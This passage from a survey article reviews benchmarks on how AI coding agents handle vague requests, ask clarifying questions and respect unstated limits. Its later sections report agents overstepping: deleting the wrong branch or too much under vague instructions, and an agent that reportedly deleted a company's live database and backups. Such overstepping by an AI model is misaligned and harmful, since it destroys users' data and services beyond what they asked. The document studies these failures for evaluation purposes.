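Two assumptions make these estimates generous. The first is that any question, however narrow, restores all the missing information, so an agent that asks only about the file format gets credit as if the user had explained the whole goal. The second is that the agent continues as if it had known everything from the start, with no wasted work to undo and no penalty for rules it broke before asking. But the estimates are based on how often agents asked when nobody was there to reply. An agent that expected an answer might ask more, so 36.6% is not an upper limit.

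The estimates reverse the order of the two goal conditions. A missing goal did more damage than an ambiguous one, but agents asked about missing goals more than twice as often, so answers would have helped more. A missing goal is probably easier to notice than a vague one. Missing constraints are even harder to notice, because an agent with a clear goal and working tools never gets stuck. Agents asked questions in 4.9% of the runs with missing constraints, so the estimate for that condition is low.

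How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs, against 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) found a similar dependence when agents were given a strongly worded order to ask. With that order, success rose from 7% to 53% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, but Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code reached only 12%.

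### Checking by trial that a gap matters

Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had already run an experiment in which agents did get answers. Their method, LHAW, published in February 2026, starts with tasks from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of online tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing real code. They kept only tasks on which agents did reasonably well with the complete prompt, so that later failures would more likely come from the missing information than from the difficulty of the task.

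A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first divides each prompt into small pieces of information. It gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1: criticality, meaning how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and guessability, meaning how easily an agent could recover the right one. The priority for removal is

criticality × (1 − guessability)

Suppose a payroll task specifies the name of the output file. A wrong name fails the task and the agent can't guess the right one, so the name's priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of the attendance file is just as critical, but the agent might find it by listing the folder, so its priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

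The model then rewrites the prompt, deleting one or two of the pieces or making them vaguer. In one office task, the original prompt specifies sky blue for the spreadsheet headings and gives an exact colour code. With that detail deleted, the agent is told to change the colour but not which colour to use. The vaguer versions use the phrases "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color".

In a test on 233 rewritten office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash failed every attempt on 146 when details were deleted and on 173 when they were made vague. AM-Bench found the opposite, with missing information hurting performance more than ambiguity. The results probably differ because AM-Bench's ambiguous prompts often keep the right answer among several candidates, whereas a vague detail such as "a specific shade of blue" tells the agent little more than omitting the detail would, and may hide that anything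 is missing.

The scores are only predictions, so Pu and colleagues test every rewritten prompt by having agents attempt it several times. They call the gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed and the results vary, and benign if every attempt succeeds, since the agents evidently didn't need the missing detail. They also discard prompts that have turned into a different but valid task. The final collection has 285 prompts, with 100 each from MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro and 85 from TheAgentCompany.

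The experiment covered five models from late 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, with and without a tool for asking questions. Another language model, GPT-4.1 by default, played the user. It had the complete prompt and the missing details, with instructions to answer only from them. The results below are pass@3 scores for MCP-Atlas.

| Model | Complete prompt | Incomplete prompt | Incomplete prompt with questions | Runs with a question | Points gained per question |
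|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% or 77% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

(For Gemini 3 Pro, Pu and colleagues report a gain of 26 points in one place and 31 in another.)

Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss on average, but no model got back to its original score. The benefit came mostly from tasks with outcome-critical gaps, on which the models scored between 8% and 14% without questions and between 52% and 76% with them. On tasks with benign gaps, they scored at least 90% without questions. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on the benign tasks when it could ask, but there were only 20 of them, so the difference could easily be chance.

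The gain per question is the rise in pass@3 divided by the total number of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points from 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. With 100 tasks, that is about six questions for every extra task solved, counted across all three attempts at each task. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points, but it asked so many more questions that its gain per question was less than half as large. The measure doesn't account for how much a question annoys the user. Because it divides by every question in the experiment, it makes sense only for comparing models on the same tasks with the same number of attempts.

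Pu and colleagues also varied what Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user. When the prompt described a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions and completed 16.7 points more of the intermediate steps than it did without asking. When the prompt described a supervisor sitting beside it, ready to help, it asked 266 questions and the gain was 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added about nine points, so they helped less, on average, than the first 124.

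Asking questions helped less on the other two benchmarks. On TheAgentCompany, removing information cut average success from 66% to 30%, and questions raised it to only 37%. On SWE-Bench Pro, average success fell from 91% to 73% and recovered to 79% with questions. Nearly all of that recovery came from GPT-5.2, which asked in 81% of runs and rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

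These rates probably overstate how often the same agents would ask in ordinary use. To introduce the tool, the researchers added the warning "This task may be missing critical information" to the agent's instructions. People who leave something out by accident do not include such a warning. The warning itself could also account for some of the improvement, because the comparison introduces it together with the chance to ask.

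### When the answer comes late

A question asked halfway through a job may come too late to help, which AM-Bench's estimate doesn't account for. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested the effect of timing on 84 of the LHAW prompts. They gave agents the missing information at a fixed point in each run, whether or not the agents had asked for it.

Timing mattered most for goals. On MCP-Atlas, pass@3 was 80% with the complete prompt and 40% with the goal missing. Agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through the task reached 78%, and those that learned it 30% of the way through reached 50%. By 70%, the information no longer helped. AM-Bench's assumption is therefore reasonable if the agent asks about the goal at once, but much too generous if it asks late.

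Other kinds of information followed different patterns. When the prompt did not say which data to use, success fell from 57% to 33%, and even an early answer raised it only to 46%. In code repair, a missing constraint was still useful near the end, with 68% success for agents that learned it then and 56% for agents that never did. A late constraint may only require correcting existing code, whereas a late goal can make all the work so far useless. The percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern because the groups are small, with 5 to 28 combinations of prompt and model for each kind of information on MCP-Atlas.

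### Gaps that no user left

In all of these experiments, a researcher or a language model decided what to leave out. Real users often leave out what seems obvious, while LHAW gives priority to removing details that matter a great deal and that an agent cannot guess. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) had people create the gaps, but kept only tasks on which agents almost always failed without answers. On the software tasks, success rates were 67% to 85% with full information and 1% to 9% when agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

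Such drops show how badly agents handle gaps chosen to make them fail, not how much a typical short prompt lowers performance. The cuts that Kim and colleagues modelled on real requests reduced performance by only 6.4 points on average. LHAW's overall averages also depend on the mix of gaps its designers chose. Half of the MCP-Atlas prompts are outcome-critical, compared with 31 of the 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, which helps explain why performance fell so much further on MCP-Atlas.

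Cutting information out of a finished prompt can also leave text that nobody would write. LHAW deleted the instruction to centre the cells in the spreadsheet task, which left "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". Akli and colleagues had a language model judge whether their altered prompts read like something a developer might write. Among detailed competition problems with one requirement removed, the model rated only 61% as plausible. An odd sentence might alert an agent to a gap that it would miss in a natural request, or it might confuse the agent.

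Changing a prompt's wording can affect results for reasons unrelated to missing information. Akli and colleagues tested ten models and found that removing or blurring details often hurt performance on short problems but made almost no net difference on long ones, whose examples and explanations repeat much of the same information. Many individual results on the long problems still changed, some for the better and some for the worse. In one problem about the shortest route through a set of cities, the prompt stated a maximum road length and warned about large numbers. A model given this prompt used a formula that works only for certain maps, but it found the correct method when the limit was removed. An experiment could separate the effect of wording from the effect of lost information by also testing a fully rephrased prompt that omits nothing, but none of AM-Bench's seven conditions does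 this.

These experiments are also limited by their tasks, which all started as complete specifications with results that a program could check. Ana's request for bill splitting never had a complete version, and no experiment that starts from one can measure how well an agent helps her decide what she wants.

A lower score also doesn't show what went wrong in a run. Huang and colleagues looked at 141 runs of GLM-5.3 in Codex with the goal missing. In 112 of them, the agent broke no rules but did not finish. It asked for the missing information in 55 of those runs and did not ask in the other 57, but all 112 count as the same failure in the success rate.

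## Whether agents notice gaps and ask the right questions

To recover from an incomplete request, an agent has to notice that something is missing, ask a question that matters and use the answer correctly. An agent building Ana's bill-splitting page could fail at any of these steps. It might not notice that it needs to know how to count a couple, or it might ask about colours instead. It might also learn that a couple counts as two people and still charge Cleo and Dan a single share.

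*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the three abilities separately. It was first released in February 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The benchmark starts from the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had judged clear enough to solve. GPT-4o condensed each issue into a summary meant to convey the general problem but omit the details needed to fix it.

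The agents worked under three conditions. In the Full condition, they received the original issue. In the Hidden condition, they received only the summary and had nobody to ask. In the Interaction condition, they received the summary and could question a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o, who had the original issue and knew which files needed changing. If the answer wasn't in that material, the user replied, "I don't have that information."

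The summaries are vaguer than most real reports. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with real issues that people had left underspecified, and found that the real issues contained more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the fault. The gaps in the summaries are large enough that they should be easy to notice.

### Noticing the gap

To test whether agents notice gaps, the researchers randomly gave each agent either a full issue or a summary. They told the agent it could ask questions and recorded whether it did so in its first three turns. The neutral instructions invited questions if anything was unclear. The strongest instructions told the agent that its success depended on having every relevant detail.

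| Model | Needless questions, neutral | Missed gaps, neutral | Needless questions, strong | Missed gaps, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

"Needless" is the share of full issues on which the agent asked something, and "missed" is the share of summaries on which it asked nothing. When urged to ask, only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Deepseek asked less than it had without the urging. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything, although it was one of the better programmers in the group.

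Those models are now several generations old. Later experiments used different tasks, so comparing scores can't reveal a trend, but they show that newer models still have the problem. Gulati and colleagues gave three models from late 2025 a tool for asking questions and ran each 100 times on office tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the run, respectively. Judging by the researchers' timing experiment, an answer about the goal may come too late by then to help much.

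Agents also can't see some gaps at the start. Trinh and colleagues designed HiL-Bench so that agents come across gaps as they explore the code or database. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it could only read the request. A test limited to the first three turns, like the one above, would miss much of this ability. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about only 27% to 36% of the gaps, even with access to the code.

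### Choosing a question that matters

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a question is worth considering by checking whether different answers make the program behave differently. The method generates many possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already settles. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if at least two of the three programs for each answer agree on an output and the outputs for the two answers differ.

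For Ana's request, the question about couples would pass because the two groups of programs would charge Ben different amounts. A question about which programming library to use would probably fail because the amounts would be the same.

Fang and colleagues tried the method on short programming problems for which a benchmark lists the key questions. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself what to ask, 59% of its questions were on the list, but it asked far too few and covered only 15% of the key questions. With the new method, it covered 37%, though the share of its questions on the list fell to 50%. Writing six programs per question is feasible for a short function but would be expensive for a whole application. The test also doesn't measure how much a difference matters, so a question about whether the newest bill appears first or last would pass as easily as the one about couples.

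In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing information hurts coding agents most. They sorted the gaps in 112 vague GitHub issues into six categories, such as error information, expected behaviour and software versions. They then had GPT-5 remove randomly chosen categories from clear issues and ran a coding agent on 700 of the shortened versions. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

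They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for success among the categories. This method estimates how much the predicted chance of success changes when a category becomes available, averaged over the possible combinations of the others. Error information ranked first, with about a third of the total influence, and expected behaviour ranked fifth. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is tentative. The ranking also comes from bug repair, where an error message can lead the agent to the faulty line. Expected behaviour is likely to matter much more for Ana's page, which doesn't exist yet and has no errors to report.

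A question can target the right information and still be useless if the user doesn't know the answer. *Asking What Matters* counts a question as answerable if its answer appears in the original issue but not in the shortened one. Answerable questions tended to ask for something concrete that the user could see or do. For example, a user can answer "Which Python version?", but "What is the optimal version?" requires them to work out something the agent should. Ana could say whether Cleo and Dan share a bank account, but not how the site should store their balances.

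### Training a model to ask

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig used these findings to train CLARITI, a small 8-billion-parameter model that writes questions for a separate coding agent. They started with 3,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and a reward pushes it towards the better ones. The obvious reward, whether the agent eventually fixes the bug, would require running the whole agent for every set of questions, and a failure would not show which question was at fault.

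They rewarded four properties of the questions instead:

r = ¼(r_new + r_varied + r_answerable + r_relevant)

The first term is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer. The second penalises stock questions that would suit any issue. The third is the share the user can answer, and the fourth gives more weight to the categories that most affect success. A model can easily score well on answerability by asking for facts it already has. The checks therefore run in order, and a set of questions that fails an early one gets no reward.

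On 250 shortened issues, with the same coding agent throughout, the results were as follows.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after the first stage of training | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI, fully trained | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed (full issue) | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI resolved three more issues than GPT-5, a difference that could be due to chance, but it asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered three quarters of the success lost to the missing information, probably because more of its questions sought error information (26%, compared with 10% of GPT-5's). On one issue, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and GPT-5 nano asked only redundant ones.

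### Why more questions may not help

In the same experiments, success levelled off as agents asked more questions, and a smaller share of the questions were answerable. An agent that asks its best questions first soon runs out of gaps that the user can fill. After that, each question uses up the user's patience and adds text that the agent must read and may misapply.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig go further and argue that unanswerable questions are harmful. Their evidence is a version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerability, which solved only 24.4% of issues. The agent solved 22.4% with no questions, so the questions barely helped but were not clearly harmful. With GPT-5 nano's questions, which were no more answerable, the agent solved 29.6%.

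*Ambig-SWE* has another example of wasted questions. When forced to ask, Qwen 3 Coder asked the user 6.0 questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, but they gained about the same amount of new information. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find there, while Qwen asked immediately, including about details that were already in the code.

### Using the answer

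When the Ambig-SWE prompt required agents to ask questions, every model solved more issues than it did from the summary alone, but fewer than it did with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 54%. Some models also ignored the answers they received. Qwen sometimes asked which file to change, got the answer and then searched the code for the file anyway.

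A low score after a conversation could mean that the agent never got the information, misunderstood it or couldn't write the code. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these causes using 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client for as long as it likes. The evaluators then copy the conversation into two separate runs, one in which the agent builds the software and one in which it answers questions about what the client wants. Because the runs are separate, these questions can't give the agent hints while it builds.

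GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every test on 67% of the tasks and scoring 87.5% on the quiz. Claude Opus 5 followed with 63% and 84.0%. Across the nine models, agents seldom misunderstood the client, giving wrong answers about 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. In another 6% to 8% of all requirements, the agent described the behaviour correctly but built it wrongly. Even small error rates lower the success rate considerably, because a task has about five requirements and all must work. If each requirement had an independent 93% chance of working, the whole task would succeed about 70% of the time (0.93⁵).

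Li and colleagues also tested two of the weaker models with no client contact and, separately, with the complete requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of tasks with no contact, 49% after asking questions and 75% with the complete requirements. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. The scores without contact are so low partly because the tests require particular inputs and outputs, some of which the agent can learn only from the client. The instructions also tell agents to clarify such details, so the benchmark shows how agents use a conversation with the client but doesn't test whether they would start one unprompted.

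Models that ask the most efficient questions don't always end up with the right requirements. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models turned requests averaging 13 tokens into full requirements documents by questioning a simulated user. A third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions uncovered a requirement, the best rate of six models, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the worst rate, at a fifth. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote by far the best documents, scoring 0.73 to Gemini's 0.36 on a scale that adds a point for each requirement covered, subtracts one for each contradicted and averages the total. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the best documents when it couldn't ask questions, so part of its advantage was better guessing.

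### When a question is worth its cost

A question takes the user's time, and a wrong guess may take more. The simplest rule is to ask when

p × R > q

where p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, R the cost of putting the mistake right and q the cost of answering the question. If the user might not know the answer, the left side should also be multiplied by the chance that they do.

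Suppose nine groups in ten count a couple as two people, so an agent that assumes this for Ana has a 10% chance of being wrong. If her friends notice only after they have paid one another, she might spend 90 minutes recalculating the bills and arranging refunds. Guessing would therefore take an average of 0.1 × 90 = 9 minutes of her time, while reading and answering a question takes two, so the agent should ask.

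Now suppose the agent doesn't know whether to list the newest bills first. It might have a 30% chance of guessing wrong, but Ana would notice at once and could have it changed in a minute. Guessing adds 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 minutes on average, while asking still adds two. The agent should guess here, even if it were certain to be wrong, because correcting the mistake takes less time than asking.

The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) applies this idea to agents, weighing the expected benefit of an answer against the user's effort in giving it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) adds the possibility that the user will correct the agent without being asked. Its system generates several things the user might mean, simulates the user's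 reply to a question and reaction to an immediate attempt, and chooses the option with the higher expected value after accounting for the effort involved.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the system on ambiguous factual questions and household planning, not on coding. When users could correct a wrong answer, the system asked less and needed fewer exchanges in total than the other methods in that comparison. Ordinary reasoning models didn't work out when to ask by thinking longer. Above a low level of reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications. The researchers suggest that it spent the extra effort on composing a better answer rather than on checking whether it had understood the question.

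### Asking first or stating an assumption

Chen and colleagues argue that an agent given a vague request should ask questions before it builds anything, because a wrong guess at the start affects the design, code and tests that follow, and the user may pay for hours of misdirected work. The other view is that the agent should choose a sensible interpretation, state it plainly and proceed. The user then soon has something to try, and people often find it easier to say what is wrong with a program than to describe the right one in advance.

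Stating the assumption can reduce the time Ana loses to a wrong guess. If the finished page comes with the note "I've counted couples as two people" and she reads it before anyone pays, a correction might take five minutes instead of 90. The expected time lost by guessing drops to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 minutes, which is less than a question would take. If she ignores the note, the expected loss is still nine minutes. With these numbers, guessing with a note is better than asking only if she is at least 82% likely to read the note in time. The note also has to be in words she understands, since she would never see a comment in the code.

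Chen and colleagues found evidence for both views in their experiment. They had GPT-5.6 Sol build software in Codex from the short request alone, from a requirements document it had written without help, and from one it had written after asking questions.

| Type of software | Request alone | Own assumptions written out first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
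| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Writing out its assumptions helped the agent even though nobody read them, perhaps because it had to plan the details before coding. Asking questions helped more, but the comparison favours asking. The simulated user answered from a document that a language model had reconstructed from material including the benchmarks' grading criteria and tests, and asking carried no penalty. The user also had no chance to read and correct the assumptions, when allowing corrections is the main advantage of stating them.

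On a benchmark that doesn't answer agents' questions, such as AM-Bench, an agent that waits for an answer fails, while one that guesses passes if its guess matches the reference specification. The agent gets no credit for stating its assumption, because the hidden tests check only the result. Trinh and colleagues object that such scoring rewards lucky guesses and encourages developers to deploy agents that don't ask questions.

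Benchmarks with a simulated user can have the opposite bias. If they don't penalize questions, an agent loses nothing by asking about everything. HiL-Bench counters this by also scoring the share of questions that are relevant. But agents almost never pass its tasks without answers, so an agent that makes a careful assumption instead of asking will almost always fail.

An agent can both ask and assume if its harness lets it keep working while it waits for an answer. It could ask Ana how to count couples, tell her that it will count each couple as two shares for now, and change the rule if her answer differs. If she didn't reply, it would do as well as an agent that had only assumed.

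## Unstated limits on security and on what an agent may touch

An agent building Ana's bill-splitting page has a reason to ask whether a couple counts as one person or two, because it cannot divide a bill without deciding. Nothing similar prompts it to ask whether strangers may see the debts, because the page works either way. Ana will log in, see her balance and be satisfied, and she is unlikely to log out and check whether the page still opens.

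A limit is a requirement about what must not happen. People who ask for a feature are thinking about what it should do, so they seldom mention limits. AM-Bench's agents finished as many tasks when the limits were missing.

SusVibes, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues released in December 2025, tests whether an agent's code is secure against attackers. UnderSpecBench, from July 2026, tests whether an agent changes only what its user meant it to change.

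### Features that people had once got wrong

To build their tasks, Zhao and colleagues started with about 20,000 records of security repairs in open-source software and kept those from Python projects whose programmers had added tests with the repair. For each one, they went back to the version just before the repair and had an agent delete the flawed feature. Another agent, told not to mention security, then wrote a request for the missing feature. The agent under test gets this request and the whole project, which averages 236,000 lines of code, and has to write the feature again.

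The functional tests check that the feature works, and the security tests are the ones the programmers added with their repair. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the flawed human version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. Because a test written for one repair might reject another equally safe one, five software engineers reviewed the security tests and rewrote those that were too narrow. That left 186 of the 200 tasks.

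One task is to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Claude 4 Sonnet's version passed the functional tests, but it skipped the slow calculation of a normal check when an account had no usable password. Because those replies came back faster, an attacker could time them to work out which usernames exist. The secure version runs a fake check so that the reply takes about as long as a normal one.

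One can reasonably expect a specialist to think of that, though perhaps not a hobbyist. Another task has a limit that is much easier to infer. The task is to write the part of a web library that restores a visitor's login session, and the code has a setting for how long a session may last. Gemini 2.5 Pro's version stored the setting and read the time when the session began, but never compared them, so a stolen login would work indefinitely. The request did not need an explicit instruction to make sessions expire, because a maximum age has no other purpose.

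### Two ways to count secure solutions

Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, an open-source harness, produced the most working code of the 12 combinations tested. It passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks and both sets of tests on 11.8%. (The version of December 2025 had reported 61% and 10.5%, according to the software security company Endor Labs.) The 11.8% is a share of all the tasks, including those on which the agent never got the feature working. In whole numbers, 106 solutions worked and 22 of them were secure:

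22 ÷ 186 = 11.8% of all tasks

22 ÷ 106 = 20.8% of working solutions

So about 79% of the working solutions contained the flaw, not 88%.

The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between models. A model can raise its secure share of all tasks by getting more features to work, even if its working code is no more likely to be secure. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared four models on the tasks that all of them had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the fewest tasks overall but had the highest secure share on these, at 30.4%, compared with 18.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. These shares are rough, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks in any harness.

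Zhao and colleagues conclude that a vibe coder who accepts whatever passes the functional tests will introduce a vulnerability about 80% of the time. That figure applies only to features like those in their benchmark, SusVibes. Each task was chosen because a human programmer had already introduced a vulnerability when writing that feature, so the rate for ordinary features could be much lower. For the same reason, SusVibes cannot show whether agents introduce vulnerabilities more often than people do.

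### How newer agents score

The models in that experiment date from 2025. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, now ranks newer agents on 200 SusVibes tasks in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. Unlike the original scoring, Endor Labs' scoring leaves out tasks whose security tests require details that an agent is very unlikely to guess, and gives no credit when the agent looked up the known fix or reproduced it from training data (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*).

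| Date | Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 in Cursor | 72.6% | 29% | 40% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

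The February result is a better baseline for measuring progress than the original 11.8% because it repeats the combination that did best in the original experiment. From that baseline, the secure share of all tasks rose almost fivefold in nine months. Some of that rise is due to harnesses, since Fable 5 reached 29% in Cursor (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5, take two*) but only 19.6% in Claude Code.

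The latest result, Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, puts Fable 5.2 level with Fable 5.1 at the top of the table for security. Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the original fix, which helps explain its low functional score. Of its working solutions, 57% were secure, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. But the removals mean that these figures cover different mixes of tasks, so they are weak evidence that the newer model is more careful.

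Passing the functional tests therefore reveals little about security. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives an example from the compiler for the Vyper programming language. The safe code copies the contents of a list and then records its length. If a programmer swaps those two lines, every functional test still passes, but a program can now write past the end of the list. For $672, Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure. Vibe coders by definition skip the security check, which Haynes estimates would take an engineer half an hour per working solution and cost about $7,800 in total.

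Agents sometimes find an unstated limit on their own. In one task, the agent had to make the error log of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, available over the network. Fable 5.1 read the code that serves files and noticed that the simplest method would bypass the login check. It was the only agent in the table to choose a method that requires a login. Ana's page needs the same kind of protection, and an agent could learn how to provide it by reading how her site handles logins.

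### Acting on the wrong thing

Other limits apply to what the agent does while it works. In 2026, an agent assigned to a test system at the software company PocketOS reportedly deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them. Agents also overstep in smaller ways in recorded sessions with developers. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that measures how often vague requests lead agents to overstep.

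The benchmark has 69 families of tasks from the daily running of software, such as deleting old files, restarting a service or silencing an alert. Within a family, the workspace and the correct action stay the same, while the request varies on three scales:

- **Clarity of intent** has four levels. The clearest states the action outright, and the vaguer ones remove context and add details suggesting a live system.
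- **Certainty of target** also has four levels, from the full name of one object to a phrase such as "the old one" that could fit several.
- **Possible damage** has two levels, depending on whether the request places the action in a contained area or in a shared or live system.

Combining them gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 requests per family, or 2,208 in total.

After each run, a program compares the system with its earlier state. The run counts as a safe success if the agent carried out the intended action on the intended object and did nothing more. It counts as a wrong target if the agent acted on any other object, and as excess scope if the agent did more than the job required, for example by using a command that deletes too much. Acting on something that belongs to another person can count as both errors, so the two error rates overlap.

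Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness and let them run commands without asking for permission. None of the combinations used the strongest models of 2026.

| Agent | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope | Either error, among runs that acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 48% | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 58% | 38.3% |
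| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 48% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 58% | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 48% | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 68% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 83% | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 56% | 1.7% |

The paper's abstract reports that agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but these percentages exclude runs in which the agent did nothing. Across all runs, the range is 27% to 46%.

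DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and also the most errors, because it acted far more often than the others and almost never asked. It would rank first on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks. A model that asked often was not always careful when it acted. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, but it was also more likely to overstep in Codex when it did act.

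### From a named branch to "the old one"

One family of tasks involves deleting stale branches. A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. The requests below illustrate the two ends of each scale for a user who wants to delete only the branch called `login-test`. The percentages are averages over all 69 families and all five agents, for runs in which the agent acted.

| What varies | Illustrative request | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope |
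|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: clear | "Delete the branch `login-test`." | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target: vague | "Delete the old branch." | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent: clear | "Delete the branch `login-test`." | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intent: vague | "We go live tonight and `login-test` is still there. Sort it out." | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Damage: contained | "Delete `login-test` from my practice copy." | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
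| Damage: shared | "Delete `login-test` from the company's main copy." | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

The same request has different scores in the first and third rows because each row averages over every level of the other two scales. The 67.9%, for example, includes requests that name the target but are vague about the action.

Vague targets caused by far the most harm. In the logs, agents given a vague target usually picked a plausible object they found in the workspace and acted on it. Vague intent caused less harm because, as Ji and colleagues explain, if the request names a single object, an agent can often work out what to do with it.

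If several branches are old, no agent can reliably tell which one the user means, so the vague request partly explains the 8.6% rate of safe success. Deleting the wrong branch is harder to excuse, because an agent that cannot identify the right one can ask before deleting anything. Agents did ask more often as the target became vaguer, but they still acted in about 60% of runs at the vaguest level.

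The level of possible damage made almost no difference to agents' errors or to how often they acted, which was 65.5% of the time for contained areas and 64.0% for shared ones. These averages include many clear requests that an agent should carry out in either place, so they don't necessarily show recklessness. Also, only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the workspace would have found the same files and services either way. A better test would be whether agents become more cautious when a request is both vague and dangerous.

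The type of system mattered more than any description of the danger. Excess scope occurred in 14% to 38% of runs on tasks that change a single object, such as a file or a tracker issue. It rose to 60% on tasks that change how a service runs and receives traffic, and to 77% on those that change infrastructure and monitoring. There, a setting that appears to affect only one item can affect everything that shares it.

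### Whether users should just state their limits

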